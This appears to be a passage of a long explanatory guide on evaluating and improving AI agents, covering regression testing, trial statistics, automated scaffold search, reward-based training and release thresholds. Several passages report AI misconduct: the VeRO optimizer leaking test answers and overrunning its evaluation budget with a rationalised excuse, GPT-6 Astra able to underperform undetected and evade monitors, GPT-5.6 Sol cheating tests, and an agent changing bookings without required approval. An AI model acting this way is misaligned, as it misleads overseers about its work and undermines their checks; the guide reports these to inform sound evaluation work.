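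Even when the model is at fault, most product teams don't train it. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), 70% of the 20 teams interviewed used existing models without changing their weights. These teams have to switch models, change the scaffold to work around the weakness, or limit what the agent does.

### Testing both sides of a change

Once the developer has a likely cause, they should make one change, repeat the target test and then run the regression suite. If they change the prompt and a tool together and the score rises, they won't know which change helped, or whether one of them did harm.

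A regression suite can only detect losses in behaviour it covers. Anthropic learned this when it built tests for web search in its Claude.ai chatbot. If every task requires a search, an agent that searches for everything gets a perfect score. The team therefore included both questions that require a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Reducing unnecessary searches tended to cause missed searches, and vice versa, so the team needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

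A later change to Claude Code had a similar side effect. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make the agent less wordy, then removed it four days later after finding that it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's test suite had been too narrow to detect the 3% drop in quality. Anthropic now plans to run a broader suite on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives in every session.

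A regression test is most useful when its output shows why the agent failed. In an invented insurance example from Anthropic's training material, someone removes a line about logging from an agent's instruction file. The agent then writes code that logs a customer's name and phone number. The test suite blocks the edit and prints the offending log entry, so the reviewer can see at once which line to restore.

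### A hypothetical decision

Test results often don't make it clear whether to keep a change. For example, a developer might instruct a coding agent to run a project's tests before submitting a repair, because it sometimes skips them. The agent's score on 50 target tasks then rises from 40% to 42%, but it fails one of 40 regression tasks, all of which the old version passed.

In this example, the agent has gained one task and lost one, and both results could be due to chance. If it normally passes each regression task 99% of the time, a run of 40 will include at least one failure about a third of the time.

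The developer starts by reading the transcripts. If a server error ended the failed regression trial, or the grader rejected a correct repair, the failure isn't evidence against the change. The developer also reads the transcript of the newly solved target task, because if the agent never ran the project's tests in that trial, the new instruction probably didn't cause the success.

If the failure looks genuine, the developer runs the lost task 20 more times with each version. The developer should leave the original failure out of this comparison, since it is why they chose the task. Suppose the old version passes all 20 trials and the new one passes 14. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the loss is probably real. If both versions passed all 20, the original failure would probably have been bad luck, although the new version's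 true success rate could still be as low as 84%.

Confirming the gain takes many more trials. With the same within-task variation as before, detecting a two-point difference on 50 tasks takes about 89 runs, or 4,450 trials, per version. The developer can reduce this number by using the transcripts to narrow the set of tasks. Suppose the old version skipped the project's tests on 12 of the 50 tasks, and the instruction matters only on those. A gain of one task in 50 is then a gain of one in 12, or about 8 points, and detecting it takes 22 runs, or 264 trials, per version. The developer has to choose the 12 tasks from the old version's transcripts before looking at the new results, and should still rerun the other 38 a few times in case the instruction does harm there.

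Suppose both the gain and the loss are real. The six failed transcripts might show that the agent ran out of time because one project's tests are slow. The developer could then instruct the agent to run only the relevant tests, and retest it on the lost task, the target tasks and the whole regression suite. If the loss remains, the decision depends on how serious the failure is. A developer might accept occasional formatting mistakes in return for more correct repairs, but not an agent that sometimes deletes a user's files. Before accepting the change, the developer should also compare both versions on held-out tasks, because they designed the instruction after studying failures on the target tasks.

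### What companies report

Claude Code's developers at first relied on feedback from colleagues and users. They later added tests for narrow behaviors such as concision and file editing, and then for more complex ones such as over-engineering (writing more elaborate code than a task needs). Anthropic says these tests helped identify problems and guide improvements.

Descript, whose agent edits videos, tests whether the agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked and does it well. People graded the results at first. Now language models grade them using criteria written by Descript's product team, and people periodically check the grades. Descript runs separate test suites for quality and regressions. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, began testing after the agent had many users and took three months to build its testing system. Automatic checks inspect the code, a browser agent tries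 out the finished app, and a language model grades things such as how well Bolt's agent followed instructions.

These accounts, all from Anthropic's guide, describe methods but give no before-and-after scores. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) includes them. Trivedy's team at LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing agents, raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, GPT-5.2-Codex.

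LangChain saved every transcript and had several agents analyse the failures in parallel. A main agent combined their findings into suggestions, which people could review. In the most common failure, the coding agent wrote a solution, reread its code, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain then prompted the coding agent to plan, build, test and fix, and added control code that intercepted it before it finished and reminded it to check its work against the task.

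The scaffold also now listed the available folders and tools at the start, warned the agent when time was running short and suggested a new approach after many edits to the same file. Some transcripts had shown the agent trying ten or more small variations on an approach that didn't work. With the highest reasoning setting throughout, the agent often ran out of time and scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% one setting lower. The final version used the highest setting for planning and checking and the lower one in between.

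The total gain of 13.7 points is probably too large to be due to chance alone. Trivedy doesn't report the number of trials or how much their scores varied, but even if each score came from a single run, the difference would have a standard error of about 5 points, assuming the same within-task variation as before. The last step, from 63.6% to 66.5%, is much less certain, and Trivedy saw no large differences between ways of dividing up the reasoning.

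Trivedy also reports no held-out tasks, although he warns that changes fitted too closely to one task can cause failures on others. LangChain found the agent's weaknesses and measured its improvement on the same 89 tasks. Some changes, such as making the agent test its code, are probably useful elsewhere. The time warnings may be less useful because, as he notes, programming work rarely has such strict limits. The 66.5% score is good evidence that the agent improved on Terminal-Bench, but the agent probably improved less on other work.

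Successful projects are also more likely to become blog posts. A team that spent three months building tests and gained nothing has little reason to write about it, and both Anthropic and LangChain sell products to people who build agents. Even honest success stories rarely compare the team with similar developers working without the tests, who might have fixed the same problems by reading complaints. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) reports that its method helped find causes faster in case studies, but acknowledges that stronger evidence would require a large quantitative comparison of development with and without it.

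### How common these practices are

The largest recent survey, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, collected 1,340 responses in November and December 2025. Of the organisations represented, 52.4% tested agents on prepared tasks, 37.3% evaluated them in live use, and 29.5% did not evaluate them at all. Among those with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation. But 89% had some way to monitor what their agents did, so many teams collect the records they need for diagnosis without testing systematically. Human review (59.8%) was slightly more common than grading by language models (53.3%). LangChain ran the survey publicly rather than sampling developers at random, and 63% of respondents worked in technology and about half were at companies with fewer than 100 people.

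Pan and colleagues found a similar reliance on people. Their survey from July to October 2025 had 306 valid responses, including 86 about agents in production or pilot use. Only 31 of those 86 respondents answered the question on evaluation methods. Of these, 74.2% used human review and 51.6% used a language model as a judge. With so few answers, the 95% interval for human review is about 57% to 86%, and this does not account for selection bias. The researchers recruited through agent conferences, professional networks and social media, and they acknowledge that their focus on deployed agents favours successful projects.

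Their 20 interviews help explain why automated tests are less common. Fifteen teams had no set of tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, live monitoring or A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. One team had spent months writing roughly 40 test scenarios and six more months reaching 100. Three teams had tried to add their agents to the automatic checks that run whenever a programmer changes the code, but struggled because the agents' behaviour varied and was hard to assess automatically.

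Neither survey reports how many teams repeat trials or test before every release, but some projects have rules about this. Gemini CLI's *Release confidence strategy*, for example, requires a new version to score within the average range of earlier runs on a recurring test before the developers release it as stable.

Studies of public code don't rely on developers' accounts of their own work. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. It found ordinary software tests in 87.3% of the projects, but benchmarks, task-based evaluations or simulated attacks in only 49.7%. These figures count projects that contain such files, whether or not anyone runs them regularly. They may also miss private tests, and popular projects may have better tests than obscure ones.

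*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications, more than 70% of the testing effort went into tools and workflows, whose behaviour is predictable. Prompts appeared in only about 1% of the tests. Hasan and colleagues recommend regression tests for prompts, since a prompt that worked with one version of a model may stop working with the next. Their study covers unit tests, which check small pieces of code, so some of these projects may test their prompts through whole tasks instead. If a project doesn't test its prompts at all, a developer who rewords one has to judge the effect from a few manual trials or wait for users to complain.

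## Experiments in which test scores select the changes to an agent

A developer who writes each change by hand might test ten versions of an agent in a month. A program can write and test dozens overnight and keep the one with the highest score. That score usually overstates the version's ability, and the error grows with the number of versions tested.

Suppose 20 versions of an agent are equally good, and each version's test score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The largest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the highest score overstates that version's ability by about 2.8 points on average. The average overstatement would be 1.7 points with 5 versions and 3.8 points with 100.

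Real versions also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation τ and the measurement error has a standard deviation s, the real share of the winner's apparent lead over the average version is, on average,

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

Suppose the true scores of 20 versions of an agent have a standard deviation of 1 point (τ), and the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points (s). The highest-scoring version then appears 3.4 points better than the average one, but only 31% of that lead, about 1.0 point, is real. Running each version four times halves s, and the winner's real lead rises to about 1.5 points. Choosing the highest scorer is sensible in both cases, but the developer should rerun the winner and report only the new runs.

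### Lucky scores and fitted changes

Rerunning the winner removes the effect of luck, but it cannot reveal changes that help only on the tasks used to choose them. For example, a program might add the location of a log file to an agent's prompt because three benchmark tasks store their logs there. The agent may then solve those three tasks in every run but do no better on other people's computers. This can happen without cheating, because a program that tries many changes and keeps whatever helps on 89 tasks will keep some that don't help on any others.

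Held-out tasks reveal both problems. Developers usually divide the tasks into training, validation and test sets. The program can read transcripts from the training tasks. Validation scores determine which version is kept, and the developer runs the test tasks only after that choice is made. Closely related tasks, such as bugs from one software project, should stay in the same set, because otherwise details the agent picked up in training may raise its test score.

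How different the held-out tasks should be depends on what the developer wants to claim. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues distinguish four levels:

| Level | Intended use | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One kind of task under stable conditions | New examples from the same source |
| Task-specific | One kind of task under changing conditions | Examples from different conditions, such as a redesigned website |
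| Domain-general | Many kinds of task in one field | Kinds of task that nobody used during development |
| General-purpose | Any task | Whole fields that nobody used during development |

A random split of one benchmark supports only a claim at the first level.

### Limiting what repeated testing reveals

Held-out tasks gradually lose their value if a developer keeps checking scores on them. The developer learns a little from each score about which changes suit those tasks, and after seeing 50 scores has in effect used the tasks to select changes. Machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because contestants submit many entries and see a public score each time.

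Blum and Hardt proposed a remedy in *The Ladder* (2015). The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of 2 points and a previous best of 60%, an entry that scores 61.3% gets the answer "60%", and one that scores 62.6% gets "62%". Contestants can no longer learn from tiny differences. Blum and Hardt proved that, with k entries and n test examples, the error in the best displayed score is at most of the order

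$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The number of entries has little effect on the expression because it appears only inside the logarithm. But for 100 entries and 500 tasks, the expression is about 0.28, or 28 points, before any constant factor. This makes the guarantee too weak to be useful for most agent benchmarks, though the display rule still hides small, accidental gains.

The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues introduced in 2015, compares a version's scores on the training and held-out sets. The developer sees only the training score unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case the developer sees the held-out score with random noise added. For example, with a threshold of about 4 points, a developer whose agent scored 64% in training and 62% on the held-out set would see 64%, while one whose agent scored 70% and 61% would see a number near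 61%. After the method has reported a limited number of such differences, someone has to replace the held-out set. The method suits datasets with thousands of examples better than a benchmark with 89 tasks, where the noise could hide most real improvements. For small benchmarks, running the test set once is simpler.

### How an automatic improvement loop works

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI in which one agent improves another. The optimizer, a coding agent, edits the target agent's prompts, tools and control code, but not its model. It first reads the training tasks, the target agent's code and the transcripts of earlier trials. It then makes an edit, which VeRO saves as a numbered version, and requests a test run. VeRO runs that version, stores the scores and transcripts, and deducts the run from a fixed budget. If the score falls, the optimizer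 can restore an earlier version. At the end, the researchers normally keep the version with the best validation score.

VeRO blocks the optimizer from opening the test tasks, editing the grader or exceeding the budget. Ursekar and colleagues also tried giving an optimizer these rules only as instructions. While "checking" the format of the data, it printed a test question and its correct answer. It later counted nine training evaluations against a limit of eight and justified the excess by treating one as shared. A language-model judge flagged ten violations, but six were for the same overrun. One run cannot show how often optimizers break rules, but it is a good reason to enforce them in software.

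The main study had 120 experiments: eight optimizer setups on five benchmarks, with three searches each and eight test runs per search. The target agent always used GPT-4.1 mini. The most successful setup had these average results:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After optimization |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with tools) | 7% | 26% |
| τ-bench retail (customer service) | 38% | 55% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 61% | 73% |
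| GPQA (science questions) | 60% | 64% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 87% | 86% |

The optimizer helped most on tasks that require tools. On GPQA and MATH, raising the budget from 2 test runs to 32 made almost no difference, which suggests that the limit was the model's own ability.

Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that running three searches per setup captures variation in the optimizer but not in the tests, and they recommend that future work evaluate each version several times. This matters most when the validation set is small. τ-bench retail had only 20 validation tasks, so a single run would have a standard error of about 7.5 points if results varied within tasks as much as they did for the SWE-bench agent discussed earlier. In one search on MATH, the validation score rose from 78% to 92%, but the test score did not improve. GAIA had no separate test set, so the same 87 tasks were used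 to choose a version and to score it. The gain on GAIA is therefore probably somewhat exaggerated.

### Different searches produce different agents

Repeating the same search can produce a very different agent. The agents from three searches with one VeRO setup averaged 51% on τ-bench retail, and the best scored 72%. The other two must therefore have averaged about 40%, barely above the starting agent's score.

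Ursekar and colleagues found the same thing in a separate experiment on a larger test. They gave an optimizer detailed instructions for improving a simple research agent and ran four searches. The agent started at 54.7% on FACTS, a set of 890 factual questions, and the four results were 49.3%, 54.8%, 62.4% and 65.2%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the searches clearly produced agents of different quality. When they instructed the optimizer to make small changes one at a time, the results were much more consistent, between 52.1% and 54.3%, but none exceeded the starting score.

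Gains also transferred unevenly between models and benchmarks. The best retail scaffold that one setup found for GPT-4.1 mini also raised GPT-4.1's score from 55% to 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 59% to 81%. On GAIA, the scaffold from the same setup raised GPT-4.1's score by 7 points but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 6, though changes of this size on 87 tasks could be due to chance. The search that ended at 49.3% on FACTS had added a verification tool that raised the agent's GAIA score by almost 6 points but lowered its SimpleQA score by 18.

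Testing usually accounts for most of the cost of these experiments. In a VeRO case study on Terminal-Bench 2.0, one pass through the 89 tasks cost about $180, while the optimizer cost about $3 for a whole search. The best of three searches raised the number of solved tasks from 27 to 33, with 12 tasks gained and 6 lost. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time. The search also used the same 89 tasks as the final test, so even a statistically significant gain would not have shown that the agent improved on other tasks.

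### The case for Meta-Harness

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that automatic search can find general improvements. Its optimizer, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, works from a folder containing the code, scores and transcripts of every earlier scaffold. It chooses which files to read, and in the most demanding experiment it opened a median of 82 before each new proposal. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds.

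Selecting changes by test score seems to work because the optimizer can also read the transcripts. In a text-classification experiment, the best scaffold reached 56.7% on the search tasks when the optimizer could read full transcripts, but 41.3% when it saw only scores and code. Adding written summaries to the scores and code gave 38.7%, perhaps because a summary can easily leave out the detail that explains a failure.

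Lee and colleagues then tested the chosen classification scaffold on nine datasets that the search had not used, which is a harder test than new examples from the original three datasets. The scaffold averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed scaffold and 67.0% for the model without examples.

Another experiment searched for a way to help models solve olympiad mathematics problems by retrieving similar solved problems. The search used one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and 250 problems. On 200 new problems, the resulting scaffold raised the scores of all five models tested, by an average of 4.7 points. The paper's abstract calls all five models held-out, but the search had used GPT-OSS-20B. The scaffold still helped the four new models, by about 5.1 points on average. Much of the gain came from retrieval itself. An ordinary keyword search raised the five models' average score by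 3.4 points, and a standard search by meaning that returned five examples raised it by 4.0.

Meta-Harness also found a Terminal-Bench 2.0 scaffold that scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6. Terminus-KIRA, one of the two hand-designed scaffolds from which the search started, scored 74.7%. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%, respectively. Lee and colleagues state that they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. They argue that a separate test set would have left too few tasks to guide the search, and that other teams also tune their agents on this benchmark. They checked the scaffold's code for text copied from particular tasks.

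That check can find a memorised file name but not a general-looking instruction that happens to suit these 89 tasks. The 1.7-point lead over Terminus-KIRA is also smaller than its standard error, which would be about 2.3 points even with five runs per score. That figure doesn't account for choosing the best of many versions. The score of 76.4% shows that an automatic search can produce a scaffold as good as most hand-designed ones on Terminal-Bench. The experiments on new datasets and models are much better evidence that the search's improvements are useful elsewhere.

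### Better scaffolds or just more attempts

An automatic search uses many trials, so a fair comparison should give the original agent extra trials too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (July 2026). They tested another search method, Agentic Harness Engineering, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method had a budget of five attempts per task, and they averaged two runs of each.

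In "parallel sampling", the original agent makes five independent attempts and the model picks the one it thinks is best. In "sequential refinement", each attempt builds on a summary of the previous one. "Harness evolution" revises one scaffold for all tasks, while "harness scaling" revises the scaffold separately for each task. When the methods had no access to the benchmark's unit tests, the average scores were:

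| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% |

With the same within-task variation as before, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 2 points, so the evolved scaffold was no better than the starting one and probably worse than parallel sampling.

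With unit tests, parallel sampling scored 82.0% and the evolved scaffold 69.7%, but these figures are not comparable. Parallel sampling used each task's own tests to pick a correct attempt out of five, whereas the evolved scaffold's score is for one attempt. Counting the evolved scaffold's five attempts in the same way raises its score to 79.0%, 3 points below parallel sampling.

This comparison also leaves out that parallel sampling needs five attempts at every future task, while an improved scaffold needs only one. A company with thousands of tasks might therefore prefer the scaffold even if it scored somewhat lower, provided the improvement carries over to new tasks.

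To test whether the gains transfer to new tasks, Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 training, 10 validation and 34 test tasks. On the test tasks, the starting and evolved scaffolds both averaged 63.2%. With the evolved scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 was unchanged and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The data don't clearly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the method is prone to severe overfitting. On the full benchmark, the evolved scaffold had gained only about 2 points over the starting one, so there was little improvement to lose. The test set was also so small that the 95% margin for the average change is roughly ±6 points, and ten validation tasks are too few to identify the best version. Wang and colleagues found no sign of transfer but could have missed a moderate gain, and they did not test Meta-Harness, which usually searches for longer.

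### Gains on long games

The results were very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. Wang and colleagues started from a strong scaffold and let the agent revise it during each game, within a limit of 2,000 actions. An agent scores higher if it finishes levels in few actions compared with a human. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 with one it could revise, while GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Across the 25 games, the gain for Claude Opus 4.8 is almost five standard errors.

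The agents wrote new tools, including one that compares successive screens to show what an action changed and others that track routes and game states. Terminal-Bench may offer less room for new tools, because a command line is already enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve.

On five longer games from EdgeBench, the average best score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. These gains are less certain because they come from only five games. In all of these experiments, the agent adapted its scaffold to the game it was playing and kept receiving feedback. The results show that revising a scaffold can help an agent solve one difficult problem, but the experiments don't test whether the revised scaffold would help with another game.

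### Freezing a scaffold before the final test

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, used different tasks for improving an agent and for the final test. Nine models each had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve a simple scaffold, using 160 validation tasks in web search, office work and general assistance. The researchers then froze each model's final version and ran it on 448 other tasks from the same five benchmarks. The model inside the scaffold was always DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

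On the held-out tasks, the starting scaffold scored 29.7%, the version from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.3%, and the version from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.8%. A set of hand-designed scaffolds scored 47.5%. Most of the gain over the starting scaffold came from web search, where it lacked proper tools.

Freezing the scaffold prevents held-out results from influencing later edits. The main experiment did not include a comparison in which editing continued, so it cannot measure how much freezing changed the scores. It does show how far validation scores exceeded held-out scores. Huang and colleagues took the best validation score reached by each round and averaged these over the search. For Qwen3.7-Max, this average was 49.3%. It includes the weak early rounds, so the best validation score was at least that high. The frozen scaffold scored 41.5% on the held-out tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were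 50.1% and 46.3%. Luck and fitting to the validation tasks probably explain part of these gaps. Late edits that made a scaffold worse may explain the rest, because the frozen version was the last one and not necessarily the best.

Gains on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller, because the benchmark excludes many tasks on which the scaffold hardly matters. Huang and colleagues tried 12 scaffolds on 2,329 candidate tasks and kept the tasks on which better scaffolds tended to score higher, which makes the benchmark sensitive to differences between scaffolds. The 12 scaffolds came from searches by four models, and three of those models later took the top three places. The selection may have favoured tasks that suit those models' style of scaffold.

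Each search ran only once, so the half-point lead of GPT-5.6 Sol over Claude Opus 4.8 is weak evidence of which is the better optimizer. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) also compared models as optimizers and found clear differences in 7 of 10 pairs. Newer releases generally did better, but running a model in its own company's coding scaffold gave no consistent advantage.

### Reproducing the improvement process

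A laboratory has to repeat the whole search from the same starting point to find out whether an improvement method works reliably, because retesting a finished agent only shows whether that agent is good. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) did this on a larger scale than most studies, repeating each setup three times. It asked strong models to write scaffolds for weaker ones on four sets of questions about what people in a story believe or want. The strong model could test its scaffold on 195 validation questions.

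All 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini improved its score, from 48.8% to 76.3% on average. Each setup had three results, with an average standard deviation of 3.6 points, but in the most variable setup the highest and lowest were 20.1 points apart. Results differed most when the strong model wrote fixed rules for answering a type of question, because one logical mistake could make hundreds of answers wrong.

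This variation is small compared with a gain of 27 points, but it makes two search methods hard to compare. If each search has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, three searches per method give a 95% margin of error of about ±6 points for the difference between the methods. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 23 searches per method. Testing each finished agent more times would not reduce this number much, because different searches produce different agents.

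Validation scores averaged only 2.1 points higher than scores on the full set, so there was little overfitting to the validation questions. The full set of 3,900 questions apparently includes the 195 validation questions, but they are only 5% of the total, so the overlap can't change the result much.

The study also shows why testing on similar held-out questions may not be enough. BigToM's questions come from templates, and the best scaffolds used rules that solved the whole set, raising GPT-5.4-mini's score from 50% to 100%. The rules worked on new questions because those questions had the same structure. A test with stories by authors other than BigToM's would be needed to show whether the scaffold helps a model reason about beliefs in general.

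Qian and colleagues suggest building two or three scaffolds and keeping the one with the best validation score. This is good advice for a developer who needs one working agent. But a researcher who wants to report how well the method works should publish every search, including the failures, along with the number of versions tested and the rule for choosing between them.

### Tests as training rewards

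The same tests can also guide changes to the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts the model's weights so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more likely. ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test of business workflows, can supply that reward. Li and colleagues define it as

$$R=c_1\times c_2\times\cdots\times c_m,$$

where each check c is 1 if the agent meets a requirement and 0 if it does not. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if it meets all m requirements, for example by updating the right booking and changing nothing else. The program calculates the reward at the end of the conversation, so the agent may reach the correct result in any order.

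In November 2026, Microsoft published results from training the open model Qwen3.8-27B for 50 steps on tasks outside a 507-task benchmark. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that the number of benchmark tasks the model solved in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. In one task, a traveller wants to exchange a suite for a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. The model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts before training, and left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 afterwards.

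The benchmark tasks were not in the training data, so the model cannot have memorised their solutions from the rewards. The improvement is evidence that training on one set of workflows can make an agent more dependable on another. But the training and the benchmark use the same method of checking results, which seldom covers what the agent tells the customer. If training made the agent's messages less helpful while improving its database changes, the benchmark score would barely reflect the worse messages.

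### Variation between training runs

Training a model twice in the same way can give different results, so one trained model may be unusually good or bad. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project that compared ways of training agents. In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on eight different collections of tasks, with the same settings each time. The average scores on three benchmarks ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%, a spread of 7.6 points, while repeated training runs varied by 2.0 points.

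Raoof and colleagues conclude that the choice of training tasks matters, which is convincing for the best collection but less clear for the others. If the 2.0 points are the gap between the highest and lowest of three near-identical runs, one run has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Seven equally good collections would then span about 3.2 points by chance. The seven collections below the best one span 3.3, so their order may be mostly luck. An estimate from so few repeated runs is rough, and more repetitions of the middle-ranked collections would be needed to tell whether their order is real.

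The project also protected its final test well by holding back five benchmarks, including tests of medical and financial work, until its supervised training experiments were over. In these experiments, the researchers trained models on another agent's transcripts and compared 95 sources of tasks on three other benchmarks. Their final 32-billion-parameter model beat the strongest earlier model trained on open data by an average of 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had guided development. Its average lead on the five held-back benchmarks was 2.8 points, and it was almost 15 points behind on the medical one. The subjects of the tests may explain part of the gap between the two averages, but the 2.8-point lead is a better guide to how the model would do on unfamiliar work.

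### When a test stops being independent evidence

A test score is independent evidence about an agent only if the test did not help shape the agent. Once a task supplies the reward, a higher score on that task shows that training raised the reward. It does not by itself show whether the agent learned the skill, learned a shortcut that works on this task, or learned to exploit a mistake in the grader.

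Testing an agent on new tasks rules out memorised answers, but if the test uses the same grader as training, it will repeat that grader's mistakes. Some of the graders described earlier pass an agent that does nothing. Training with such a grader will reward doing nothing, and so will the test. To detect this, the developer would need people or a separately written grader to check the results. Using the same simulated customer in training and testing causes a similar problem, because the agent may learn the habits of the model playing the customer instead of how to deal with people.

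A test can also lose its independence without supplying any rewards. This happens if a developer trains ten models and selects the one with the best test score for release, or reads the transcripts of failed tests and adds similar tasks to the next round of training. The old test is still useful for finding regressions and debugging the training, but the developer needs fresh tasks to estimate how good the new agent is.

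## How test results affect release and monitoring after release

After testing a finished agent, a developer can release it to everyone, limit it to chosen customers, add safeguards or delay release. If the agent is already in use, the developer can withdraw it. Companies that build the most capable models try to make part of this decision in advance by setting thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they promise to take particular precautions.

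GPT-6 Astra crossed such a threshold in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed the release earlier in the year because of this capability, according to The Next Web (2026). Because the model had reached the threshold, OpenAI released it in stages in September, with stricter isolation inside the company, more training against jailbreaks, and automatic monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

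Companies also write their own thresholds and can change them. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, criticised this change, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). The company's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. Findings of "below the threshold" from before and after such an update are not directly comparable, just as scores from two versions of a grader are not.

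### Two errors near a threshold

If a test underestimates an agent, the developer may release a dangerous agent. This may happen because the scaffold was too weak to bring out the agent's full ability, some tasks were impossible, or the model deliberately did badly. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test undetected.

A developer may restrict an agent that poses little risk if its score is too high, perhaps because the agent copied published solutions. Cheating can also make a score hard to interpret, because the score then depends on how the tester counts the trials in which the agent cheated. *GPT-5.6 Sol Cheats the Test* (2026) reports that METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold, and that its estimate of the model's capability became unstable.

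A hypothetical developer restricts any agent that can complete at least half the hacking tasks of a certain kind. Its new agent solves 18 of 40 such tasks (45%), with one trial each. That is below the threshold, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 31% to 60%. If every success rate was equally plausible before the test, there is a 27% chance that the agent's true rate is 50% or more.

Call this chance q. If releasing an agent that is above the threshold would cost H, and restricting one that is below it would cost R, restricting has the lower expected cost when

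$$q>\frac{R}{R+H}.$$

Suppose H is nine times R, so the developer should restrict the agent if q is above 10%.

| Hypothetical evidence | Chance that the true rate is 50% or more | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 40 tasks solved | 27% | Restrict |
| 90 of 200 tasks solved | 8% | Release |
| 18 of 40, but 6 solutions copied and counted as failures | Under 1% | Release |

The first two rows have the same score, but the larger test leaves less uncertainty. If the two possible mistakes were equally bad, the cutoff would be 50% and the developer would release the agent in all three cases. Adding tasks reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. If a better scaffold would raise the score from 45% to 55%, running thousands of tasks with the weaker scaffold would only make the developer more confident in a score that is too low.

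Nobody can reliably estimate H when the possible harm is a catastrophe, so a company may set an early warning threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because models are supposed to reach that threshold before they become dangerous.

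### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to defensive security work because of the model's hacking ability. A programme called Project Glasswing gave access to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and other large companies, and to roughly 40 more organisations that maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026).

Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several security benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws. It puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

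Part of the disagreement arose because people tested different versions of Mythos Preview. Some had used an early checkpoint that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members received a much stronger one. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so a better model had little room to score higher. Anyone who relied on those comparisons would have underestimated the model.

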